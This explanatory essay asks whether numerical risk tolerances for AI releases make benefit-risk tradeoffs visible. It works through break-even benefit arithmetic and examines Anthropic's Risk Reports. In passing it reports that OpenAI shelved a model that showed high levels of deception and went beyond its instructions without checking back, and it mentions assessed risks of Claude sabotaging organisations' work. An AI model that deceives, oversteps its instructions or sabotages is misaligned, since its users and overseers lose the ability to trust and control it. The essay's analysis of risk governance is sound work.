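# Do explicit risk numbers make the benefit-risk tradeoffs of AI deployment visible?

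## What is a risk tolerance, and what is it supposed to reveal?

Each time a company finishes a new AI model, it has to decide whether to release it. A release can benefit users, science and the company, but it can also add to catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic damage or worse (laws and company policies draw that line in different places). A risk tolerance is a limit that a decision-maker sets in advance on how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. Aviation and nuclear regulators have published such limits as numbers since the 1980s, and some researchers want AI developers or governments to do the same. One argument for doing so is that publishing the acceptable risk as a number also makes the benefit-risk tradeoff public, because everyone can see the judgement that certain gains are, or are not, worth a certain risk.

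OpenAI made a judgement of this kind in September 2026, when it decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to release it in October, and it was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in areas including software engineering, cybersecurity and science. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

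OpenAI shelved the model because it judged the added risk too high, and so gave up whatever benefits those abilities would have brought its users. Some risk remained because OpenAI's existing models stayed in use. The word "bar" implies a limit, but it doesn't specify how likely or how severe a harm would have to be to cross that limit, or whether the limit would have been more lenient for a more useful model.

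### Estimates, tolerances and capability thresholds

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and apply it to AI. A rival standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether that effect is good or bad. That definition suits an organisation managing its own affairs, but it is poorly suited to asking whether gains justify a harm, because it calls both "risk".

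A likelihood also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can determine whether a risk seems acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) compares the chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm, which is usually low, with the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year, which is much higher because it accumulates over users and time. Suppose that one conversation in a billion leads to a serious harm, independently of the others, and that the system has a billion conversations a year. The chance of at least one such harm in the year is then about 63%.

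With that in hand, three things that public discussion often runs together come apart. Take the danger that a terrorist group uses a model to acquire a biological weapon, with invented figures:

- "Releasing this model would add one chance in 10,000 per year that such a group succeeds" is a risk estimate. Someone who finds the figure outrageous and someone who finds it trivial can both agree that it is correct.
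- "No release may add more than one chance in 100,000 per year" is a risk tolerance, also called a risk threshold. The model above exceeds it tenfold.
- "Any model that can give a novice working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon needs extra safeguards before release" is a capability threshold. It triggers safeguards at a level of ability and contains no probability of harm.

Other industries set explicit risk tolerances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits the paper found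 across industries and countries ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. This spread may or may not reflect large differences in benefits.

AI developers have mostly preferred capability thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found none that expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. The preference is practical, since testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how people will use it. But Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, so a capability score should be an input to a risk model. The same ability is more dangerous where many people want to misuse it and nobody has prepared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often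 neglect the outside conditions that affect its likelihood.

Someone still has to choose the level of ability at which the safeguards start, and that level carries some probability of harm even if nobody estimates it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI organisations' risk tolerances as often implicit in their policies and practices.

### Why set the limit in advance?

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, start from the fact that companies necessarily accept some risk when they train or release a model. In doing so, companies decide, without saying so, how much weight to give a human life and future generations, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Critics of risk thresholds object that society will never agree on such questions. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies are already answering them implicitly, so the difficulty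 of reaching agreement is a reason to begin the discussion early.

Koessler and colleagues' argument about timing is perhaps their most persuasive. A company that has spent heavily on a model has every incentive to conclude that its estimated risk is acceptable, whatever the estimate is. Writing down a limit before the estimate arrives prevents that form of motivated reasoning, though it strengthens the incentive to produce a low estimate. It also ties the estimate to a decision, so the company cannot simply file it away. And if the limits for different dangers use the same units, a company can spend its safety budget consistently. Capability thresholds for cyberattacks and for autonomous behaviour may accidentally allow quite different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates could provide this last advantage without any limit.

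They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the limit, because the harms fall largely on outsiders who have no part in the company's decision. Regulators also have better incentives than companies to choose a limit that suits society as a whole. If regulators don't set a limit, companies should set their own.

Koessler and colleagues want risk tolerances to inform decisions rather than determine them, because AI has caused few disasters from which to estimate the next one and risk estimates remain unreliable. They want tolerances to be used mostly indirectly. A company or regulator first defines the tolerance. It then maps the pathways from a model's abilities to the harm and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance. That level becomes the capability threshold, which governs releases.

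Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always count when people define a risk limit, and that greater benefits can justify a less strict one. Guidance on risk limits, including that of the British Health and Safety Executive, often holds that no benefit can excuse a risk above the unacceptable line, but Koessler and colleagues read this as advice for people who are applying a limit. In *Acceptable Risk*, the decision scientist Fischhoff (1994) had similarly argued against the idea of "de minimis" risks, those supposedly too small to need attention, because nobody should judge a risk apart from the benefits of the technology that creates it.

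If this is right, benefits are weighed against risks once, when the tolerance is set. After that, officials or safety staff only compare a risk estimate with a limit, and their records need not mention benefits. But Koessler and colleagues allow that a company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than its tolerance does, and keep the threshold anyway because the capabilities are so useful. The company would then have counted benefits a second time, and its tolerance would not reflect this.

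### The visibility argument

Koessler and colleagues list five advantages of risk thresholds but do not include showing the public the tradeoff, although they do call for a discussion of how much risk society will accept. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, explicitly claim that a threshold makes the tradeoff visible to the public. They propose a two-stage certificate for AI systems. A public authority first sets the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. Statistical tests then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound does not exceed the limit. The certificate covers a system's own errors within a defined range of use but not deliberate attacks, so it addresses only part of what people fear from advanced AI. The reasoning about openness, however, applies to any numerical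 limit.

Levy and Perl compare the accepted failure rate with a speed limit. Society tolerates some accidents at a given speed because it values mobility. They write that setting a failure rate for an AI system is the same kind of choice, but "explicit rather than implicit, and therefore more honest". Regulators can audit and affected people can contest value judgements that developers would otherwise bury in design decisions.

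The speed limit comparison supports Levy and Perl's argument less than it seems to. Speed limits are public and posted along the road, yet Levy and Perl themselves describe society's acceptance of the resulting accidents as implicit. Drivers can learn from a sign how fast they may go, but not how many deaths the authority expected or what value it put on shorter journeys.

For a published tolerance to make the tradeoff visible, four things have to be true:

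1. Somebody with authority over the decision will publish a number.
2. That number will reflect a weighing of the benefits.
3. Readers will be able to recover the weighing from the number.
4. The people who set the number will be answerable for it.

Each of these could fail while the others hold. Levy and Perl's worked example, an automatic emergency brake for cars, shows how a limit can be set without weighing the benefits and risks of the system it applies to. They adopt the aerospace figure of one failure in a billion hours of operation. Any weighing behind that figure was done for aircraft and did not consider the lives that automatic braking saves. The example only demonstrates the procedure, and Levy and Perl want the justification for a limit recorded beside it. But Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or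 countries, and that few had carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

Even a number that an authority works out for itself combines several judgements. Koessler and colleagues identify three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. A strict limit could therefore mean either that the authority expected little benefit or that it expected a great deal and added a wide safety margin.

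An older difficulty is how to divide the work between experts, who estimate the risk, and the public or its representatives, who choose the tolerance. In a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Fischhoff and colleagues agreed that separating facts from values greatly clarifies debates over acceptable risk, but concluded that a clean separation is often impossible because people's values shape which facts they look for. They also found that many decisions depend on how people define the problem, including which options and consequences they consider. A benefit left out of that definition will not appear in the final limit.

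Answerability depends partly on whether outsiders can compare decisions. Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI developers apply their thresholds so unevenly that regulators, users and other companies struggle to understand the risks or the choices behind them. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

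### Costs and benefits that change sides

Governments already try to set out both sides of a tradeoff in regulatory impact analyses, which state the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule. To compare saved lives with money, agencies use the value of a statistical life. Analysts derive this figure from what people pay to reduce small risks, so it doesn't put a price on any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

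People who move from this literature to AI tend to be confused by the word "benefit". A rule that makes carmakers fit better brakes might cost $300 million a year and prevent 40 deaths a year. If each prevented death is valued at $10 million, the rule is worth $400 million a year, so its benefits exceed its costs. Here the benefit is the reduction in risk, and the cost is what carmakers spend.

Suppose releasing an AI model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or $1 billion at the same rate, though applying a value drawn from small personal risks to a disaster of that size is open to dispute. Here the $1 billion is the cost. The calculation does not yet include a figure for the benefit, which is whatever the model does for medicine, science, business and its users.

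If a government proposes to forbid the release, the costs and benefits switch places again. The ban would be a safety rule like the one for brakes, so the 100 expected deaths it prevents would count as its benefit and the lost gains from AI as its cost.

When an agency quantifies the risk that a safety rule removes, it also quantifies the rule's main benefit. It then has to estimate the cost of compliance, for which there are usually prices. A developer that quantifies the risk of a release has measured only the potential harm, and the benefits are harder to price. In a rare attempt to calculate how much benefit should accompany each expected death, maritime regulators measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not capture many of AI's benefits to society, such as fundamental scientific advances.

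## What can be inferred about benefits from a stated risk number?

If a developer publishes a risk limit but no estimate of benefits, readers can still calculate how large the benefits would have to be to justify the limit, provided the developer weighs risks against benefits consistently. Security agencies run a similar calculation for rules against terrorism when they can't estimate how many attacks a rule will prevent. How useful the result is depends on how the developer set its limit.

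### The break-even benefit

Suppose that releasing a model adds a chance p per year of a disaster, that H is the money value of the harm the disaster would do, and that B is the money value of the release's benefits per year. The expected harm is p × H. A decision-maker who gives a dollar of expected harm the same weight as a dollar of benefit will accept the release only if

B ≥ p × H.

The smallest B that meets this condition is the break-even benefit.

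The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. If deaths are valued at this figure, H for a disaster that kills one million people is $14.2 trillion, excluding injuries and economic damage.

| Accepted chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Break-even benefit per year |
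|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $14.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1.42 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $142 billion |

The implied benefit depends on the value of a statistical life. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have implied a benefit of $910 million a year. The difference comes from changes in prices and incomes, and it can arise even if nobody's view of the technology changes.

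Someone who accepts a risk of p must think the benefit is worth at least p × H, and someone who refuses it must think the benefit is worth less. A risk tolerance seems to set both bounds, since the decision-maker promises to accept risks just below the limit and refuse those just above it. If so, they must think the benefit is worth almost exactly p × H, where p is the limit. This is the best case for Levy and Perl's claim that a published limit makes the tradeoff visible.

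Readers can infer something about benefits from a stated risk limit only under demanding conditions. The decision-maker must have set the limit by weighing the benefits of this particular technology, and must face a choice between taking the risk and getting nothing. The decision-maker must also consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths exactly as bad as 100 certain deaths. Finally, readers must know what the probability covers.

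### Copied limits and generous limits

Many regulators use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. Koessler and colleagues give the British Health and Safety Executive, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Maritime Organization as examples. If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, the break-even benefit at that limit is $14.20 a year for each person exposed. Nuclear plants and ships are unlikely to both provide exactly that benefit to the people they endanger, so it is more likely that regulators copied the limit than that they calculated it from the benefits of each activity.

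The limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ widely and give even odder results. The risk that British limits on transporting dangerous substances treat as acceptable implies a benefit of $14,200 a year. The Swiss equivalent for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter and implies a benefit of 14 cents a year. A tunnel's actual benefit is far greater, so Swiss officials did not set the limit at the point where a tunnel stops being worthwhile.

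Readers can also infer little about benefits from a limit set far above the risk a company expects. Suppose a company promises to stay below 1 in 10,000 but believes that its model's actual risk is 1 in 10 million. To justify the expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year, it only has to believe that the model is worth $1.42 million a year. A reader who worked from the limit would infer a benefit 1,000 times larger. If the company doesn't expect to come near the limit, it has little reason to consider whether the benefits would justify reaching it.

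Now take two companies that both publish a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for a disaster that kills a million people:

- Company A expects its model to produce benefits worth $2 billion a year. Its break-even risk is about 1 in 7,100, so its limit is close to the point at which the release would stop being worthwhile.
- Company B expects benefits of $2 trillion a year. By the same arithmetic it could accept a 14% chance of the disaster every year. It sets a far stricter limit because its engineers can meet it cheaply, and perhaps because it distrusts its own estimates.

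Both companies can sincerely hold the limit and satisfy the formula, even though their claims about benefits differ by a factor of 1,000. The limit rules out a company that expects only $1 billion a year and would still accept risk up to it, but it doesn't help readers tell A from B.

### What the probability covers

A 1 in 10,000 chance per year becomes roughly 3 in 1,000 over 30 years. If five companies each add the same risk, expected deaths rise from 100 to 500 a year, and the break-even benefit rises to $7.1 billion. The break-even benefit therefore can't be calculated from a risk limit unless the limit specifies the period and whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry.

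Koessler and colleagues explain that the level at which a regulator should set a limit depends on what the limit covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the overall limit barely changed, although someone who compared only 30 with 100 might think the regulators had become three times more tolerant.

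For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a 12-month limit could miss the attack people fear most. They also suggest that a limit might cover only the direct effects of an AI system, which would exclude harm to workers AI displaces. That may be sensible for a safety limit, but it distorts the comparison of risks and benefits if the developer counts indirect benefits such as economic growth.

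The size of the harm is just as easy to misread, because a limit on disasters that kill "at least one million people" also covers disasters that kill many more. If one in every 100 such disasters killed a billion people and the rest killed a million each, the average toll would be about 11 million. The break-even benefit at 1 in 10,000 would then rise from $1.42 billion to about $15.6 billion a year, with no change in the published limit.

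Risk aversion also changes the break-even benefit, and readers can't tell from the limit how much extra weight, if any, a government gives to deaths in large disasters. Many people would pay more to avoid a small chance of losing a whole city than to avoid the same expected number of deaths in separate accidents, and many regulators set separate limits for individual deaths and for accidents that kill groups. If a government counts each death in a large disaster ten times, the break-even benefit at 1 in 10,000 becomes $14.2 billion. The usual objection to this weighting is that a government that pays extra to avoid large disasters will save fewer lives with the same money.

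### Total and marginal risk

Many dangers that AI might worsen, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, exist without it. For these, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on marginal risk, the risk that a system adds. They want developers to express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

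But developers have to decide what "without it" means. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people would be 1 in 10,000 in a world without AI, is 2 in 10,000 with existing AI systems, and would be 2.1 in 10,000 with a new model added.

- The total risk corresponds to 210 expected deaths a year, or $2.98 billion. This includes 100 deaths that have nothing to do with AI, so AI's benefits don't have to cover them.
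- Compared with a world without AI, the risk corresponds to 110 deaths, or $1.56 billion. AI systems as a whole, including the new model, would have to provide at least that much benefit.
- Compared with the AI systems already in use, the new model adds ten deaths, or $142 million. The relevant benefit is the improvement over those systems.
- If a rival is about to release an equally capable and equally dangerous model, the new model may add almost no risk. It may also add almost no benefit, since users could turn to the rival.

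The break-even benefit of the same release therefore ranges from nearly nothing to $1.56 billion, depending on the baseline. The risk and the benefit have to use the same baseline. Otherwise, a developer can make almost any release look worthwhile, for instance by comparing the $142 million of added harm with everything AI has done for medicine.

Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use different baselines, including comparisons with human performance. They warn that if the baseline moves with each new generation of AI, absolute risk could climb unnoticed. In the example above, ten releases in a row could each comply with a limit of 1 in 100,000 added risk per release, but together add as much risk as existed before AI. Koessler and colleagues worry that if the baseline includes rivals' future models, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

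*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a more uniform method for assessing the dangers of AI misuse, with expected harm, the p × H of the formula, as the basic unit. Analysts would break each danger into representative scenarios, separate the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds, and use indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much a given model adds. This would at least make companies' figures comparable. For biological weapons, however, there was too little evidence to set a numerical threshold, so even the risk side of the formula is missing for one of the most feared dangers.

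### When the disaster would kill everyone

One could apply the formula to human extinction by multiplying $14.2 million by the 8 billion people alive, which makes H about $114 quadrillion. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in a million, the break-even benefit is then $114 billion a year. At 1 in 10,000, it is $11.4 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of annual world output, and at 1 in 100 it is about ten times annual world output.

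One reason the multiplication goes wrong is that the value of a statistical life describes small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death could rarely find $7.1 million to remove a one-in-two chance. When the risk is large, people either run out of money to pay for removing it or refuse any sum to accept it. In the extinction case, H is supposed to be the price of everyone's certain death, but there is no such price.

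A defender of the calculation could fairly use the usual figure for each person's own survival, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction exposes each person to only a 1 in 10,000 risk, which is small enough for the figure to apply. But the figure comes from people who were paying to reduce a risk to themselves while the rest of the world carried on. Extinction would also kill their children and friends, and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later.

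In principle, welfare economics uses a broader measure of benefit than the usual figure. According to *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, the benefit of a safety programme is the sum of what all affected people would pay for it. The paper describes a hypothetical ballot on which each household writes the most it would pay, knowing how the programme would affect its own safety and that of everyone it cares about. What people pay for small reductions in their own risk is not enough to infer what households would write for a programme to prevent extinction.

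Using the American figure worldwide also overstates what people would pay, because most people are much poorer than Americans. Leaving out future generations makes the estimate too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Economists who study extinction risk from AI therefore tend to use utility models, in which an extra dollar matters less as people grow richer, rather than a fixed price per life.

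Risk aversion matters most here. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction means the same expected number of deaths as accidents that kill 800,000 people every year. But the accidents would leave survivors, who could mourn, rebuild and have children. Someone could reasonably accept a technology that caused those accidents and refuse one that carried the extinction risk, even if both offered the same benefits.

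### Reading acceptable risk from history

Stated risk limits reveal little about benefits, but behaviour may reveal more. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk society accepted from existing technologies. He reasoned that society had reached an acceptable balance between benefits and accidental deaths through trial, error and correction. If so, accident statistics would reflect how society weighed benefits against risks, even if nobody had stated that judgement.

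*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) sets out the two assumptions behind inferring risk preferences from accident records. National records must be good enough to show consistent patterns, and the preferences they show must last long enough to guide future decisions. On that basis, Starr suggested that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones, and that the risk they accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit.

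The third-power relationship would allow readers to convert risks into benefits. If society accepted 1,000 times more risk from one technology than from another, the riskier one would have ten times the benefit. (The break-even formula is stricter, since a tenfold benefit can justify only a tenfold risk.)

Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and could not reproduce the relationship. Part of his evidence was that miners' accident rates rose with the cube of their wages. But miners earn most of their pay for their work, not for the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, the relationship between risk and the remaining wage became roughly a straight line. For voluntary activities outside work, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8.

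For involuntary activities, Starr had only four data points, and he placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily on the chart, with no benefit figure. The other three fitted a relationship in which risk rises with the sixth power of benefit. So if society accepts 1,000 times as much risk from one technology as from another, the riskier one has ten times the benefit under Starr's exponent of three, about 46 times under an exponent of 1.8, and only about three times under an exponent of six.

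The benefit estimates were no more reliable than the exponents. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industries and got about $100 at most. They didn't say that either figure was right. Starr's figure measures what society would lose if electricity vanished and nothing replaced it, while the lower figure is closer to what people pay for it. Anyone who tries to put a single value on AI's benefits has to choose between the same two measures.

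Otway and Cohen concluded that simple mathematical laws linking risk and benefit probably don't exist, though they credited Starr with adding proper caveats. They also noted that accident records contain deaths but not what people believed about the dangers when they made their choices. Car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford cars, whatever they thought of the risk.

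Starr's appeal to trial and error is even weaker for catastrophic risk. Society could correct its mistakes with cars and aircraft because each accident killed relatively few people and everyone else could learn from it. An error that kills millions does enormous harm before anyone can learn from it, and extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

### People accept options

A more basic objection is that choosing a technology doesn't mean finding its risk acceptable. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980; published as the book *Acceptable Risk* in 1981) argues that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks, and each option brings some level of risk along with its other consequences. The best option depends on what else is available, what people know and what they value, so no single level of risk is acceptable in all cases.

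When a family buys the only car it can afford, that doesn't mean it finds the car's crash risk acceptable. If a safer car went on sale at the same price, the family would buy it, and the risk it takes would fall without any change in its values or in how much it wants to drive. Starr's statistics don't show whether people thought a risk was worthwhile or had no good way to avoid it.

The same holds for an AI developer. Suppose, in an invented example, that it has three options and that a disaster that kills a million people is again valued at $14.2 trillion of harm. The strict safeguards reduce the danger but also block some legitimate uses.

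| Option | Benefit per year | Chance of disaster per year | Expected harm per year | Benefit minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with basic safeguards | $5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1.42 billion | $3.58 billion |
| Release with strict safeguards | $4.5 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $0.14 billion | $4.36 billion |
| No release | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The developer should choose the strict safeguards and accept a risk of 1 in 100,000. If those safeguards did not exist, it should still release the model and accept a risk of 1 in 10,000. Its values and its opinion of the model are the same in both cases. An outsider who saw only the 1 in 100,000 figure would calculate a break-even benefit of $142 million, about a thirtieth of the benefit the developer expects.

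Outsiders can infer much more when they can see the developer's options. Moving from basic to strict safeguards reduces expected harm by about $1.28 billion a year but gives up $500 million in benefits. A developer that chose the basic safeguards would have to believe that the blocked uses were worth at least $1.28 billion, that the risk was lower than it had stated, or that lives were worth less than the official figure. Critics could ask which of these it believed, but not if it had published only a limit, because almost any limit is compatible with having ignored a better option.

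Real decisions also tend to be of this kind. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its existing models stayed in use, so it was not choosing between Astra and a world without AI. A refusal like that limits how much value the company can have thought the new model would add over the alternatives, but not how much it values AI as a whole.

### What a developer would have to publish

Even the risk number is often missing at present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company's cyber threshold that refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which describes p × H without giving p or H. The assessment recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept for each danger, ideally as a probability and a severity in lives or economic damage. This would allow readers to calculate a break-even benefit. To find out what the company thinks it is getting in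 return, they would also need:

- the period, places, kinds of disaster and baseline that p covers, and any extra weight that the company gives to very large disasters
- the risk that the company expects from this release, as well as the limit
- the options it considered, including stricter safeguards, narrower access, delay and no release, with the risk and benefit of each
- the benefits of the chosen option compared with the next best one, from the same baseline as the risk
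- who receives those benefits and who bears the risk.

The formula does not show the last of these at all, because it adds up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose the million people at risk in the main example all live in one city. Each of them faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year, an expected harm of $1,420 per person at the official value. If the company and its customers elsewhere gain $2 billion a year and the residents gain nothing, the benefits still exceed the total expected harm of $1.42 billion, so the release passes the test even though the residents have good reason to object. Some safety rules do take account of who is exposed. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

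A developer could list the expected benefits in their own units, such as patients treated or hours of work saved, instead of converting everything into dollars, and leave readers to decide what they are worth. It could also exaggerate the benefits, just as it could understate the risk. But a developer that claims $5 billion a year in benefits for one option and $4.5 billion for a safer one has to explain where the extra $500 million comes from.

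## What do AI developers now say about the risks they accept and the benefits they expect?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains "whether, and if so why" it believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified. These reports are a good test of how much readers learn about the tradeoff when a developer sets out to discuss it.

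### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds but no risk tolerance. For example, Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The numbers in these thresholds measure ability and speed, not risk. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy gives no probability for "significantly", so two developers could use the same words for risks that differ a hundredfold. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves legal definitions, such as California's, to other documents.

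Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, with version 3, and now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its reason is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic thinks this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is serious, since a unilateral pause might leave total risk unchanged or even higher. But it also means that the risk Anthropic will accept depends on its rivals, and readers can't work out how far that risk might rise.

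The policy requires Anthropic to say more about benefits in one situation, when it determines that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own marginal risk is small. Anthropic must then compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also set out "the benefits, if any" of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier.

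Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

Extra scrutiny is sensible here, because "others would do it anyway" can be used to excuse almost anything. But Anthropic itself decides whether industry-wide risk is high, the policy gives no figure for "high", and the rule covers only arguments that appeal to competitors. If the company went ahead with a very risky model solely because it expected enormous benefits, the policy would require only the ordinary determination and approval.

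The policy's firmest promises to delay don't depend on benefits. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The first promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

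### The February report

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four risks. It called the risk that Claude would sabotage an organisation's work "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that Claude would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low" but with substantial uncertainty.

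Anthropic concluded that its development and release of AI so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because this work kept the company in a position to do a number of potentially beneficial things. In the body of its report, the sentence stating this conclusion begins a contrast with "while" but never completes it.

The company sorted the benefits into three groups. It puts extra effort into useful applications, such as those in life sciences, education and healthcare. It develops safety practices and makes them cheap enough for competitors to copy and for governments to require. It also informs policymakers and the public about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The discussion takes up about four pages, and its only figures for benefits are a 70–75% discount for nonprofits and a count of more than 10,000 scientists who had used the company's research tools in the previous 28 days.

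Neither figure measures a benefit, because a discount is a price and the user count doesn't show what the scientists gained. If each scientist gained time worth $1,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be about $10 million a year, less than the official US value of one statistical life.

Most of the listed benefits are reductions in AI risk. This could have made them easier to weigh against the added risk, because both can be measured in the same units without putting a price on a life. Anthropic would only have to estimate how much danger its models add and how much its research, example and advice remove elsewhere. It described the added danger with a word rather than a number, and gave no figure for the danger removed.

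It also described an effect that could outweigh both. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help competitors build theirs sooner, through copying, leaks and the investment that its success attracts. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, though Anthropic suggests that it could also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic declared that it had passed the test, but wrote that it isn't obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall, and called this a meaningful caveat to the low ratings.

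The alternative Anthropic considered was to stop being a frontier company, one whose models are among the most capable in the world. It wrote that it would then lose a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good. This comparison might show that the company should remain a frontier company, but it can't show whether a particular model should be released now, in three months or with stricter safeguards. It would favour any release the company needed to stay at the frontier. The comparison is broad partly because Anthropic intended the report to cover the whole company rather than one model, but a developer takes much of its risk one release at a time.

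The risks and benefits also cover different periods. The risk ratings describe the models Anthropic had when it wrote the report, but the company expected its opportunities to do good to grow as AI becomes more capable. More capable models would also bring larger risks, so comparing future benefits with present risks biases the result towards going ahead.

When Anthropic chooses which dangers to study, it sometimes roughly estimates each one's expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by its damage. In a footnote on sabotage, it reasons that if AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm would be about half that of the other catastrophic dangers in the report. However, it gives its overall ratings in words. It can fairly defend this on the grounds that numbers would look more precise than the evidence allows, but it used the same weak evidence to conclude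 that benefits exceed costs.

### The August report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating for misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that it was allowing for greater uncertainty.

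Anthropic had also given a Claude model access to internal messages and documents and asked it to criticise the draft. According to its critique, senior people had argued on both sides of the change. They disagreed about how large the risk was. A published risk tolerance would have shown what depended on the size of the risk, though it would not have settled the dispute. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, but had no plans to release an internal model that seemed more capable than its best public one.

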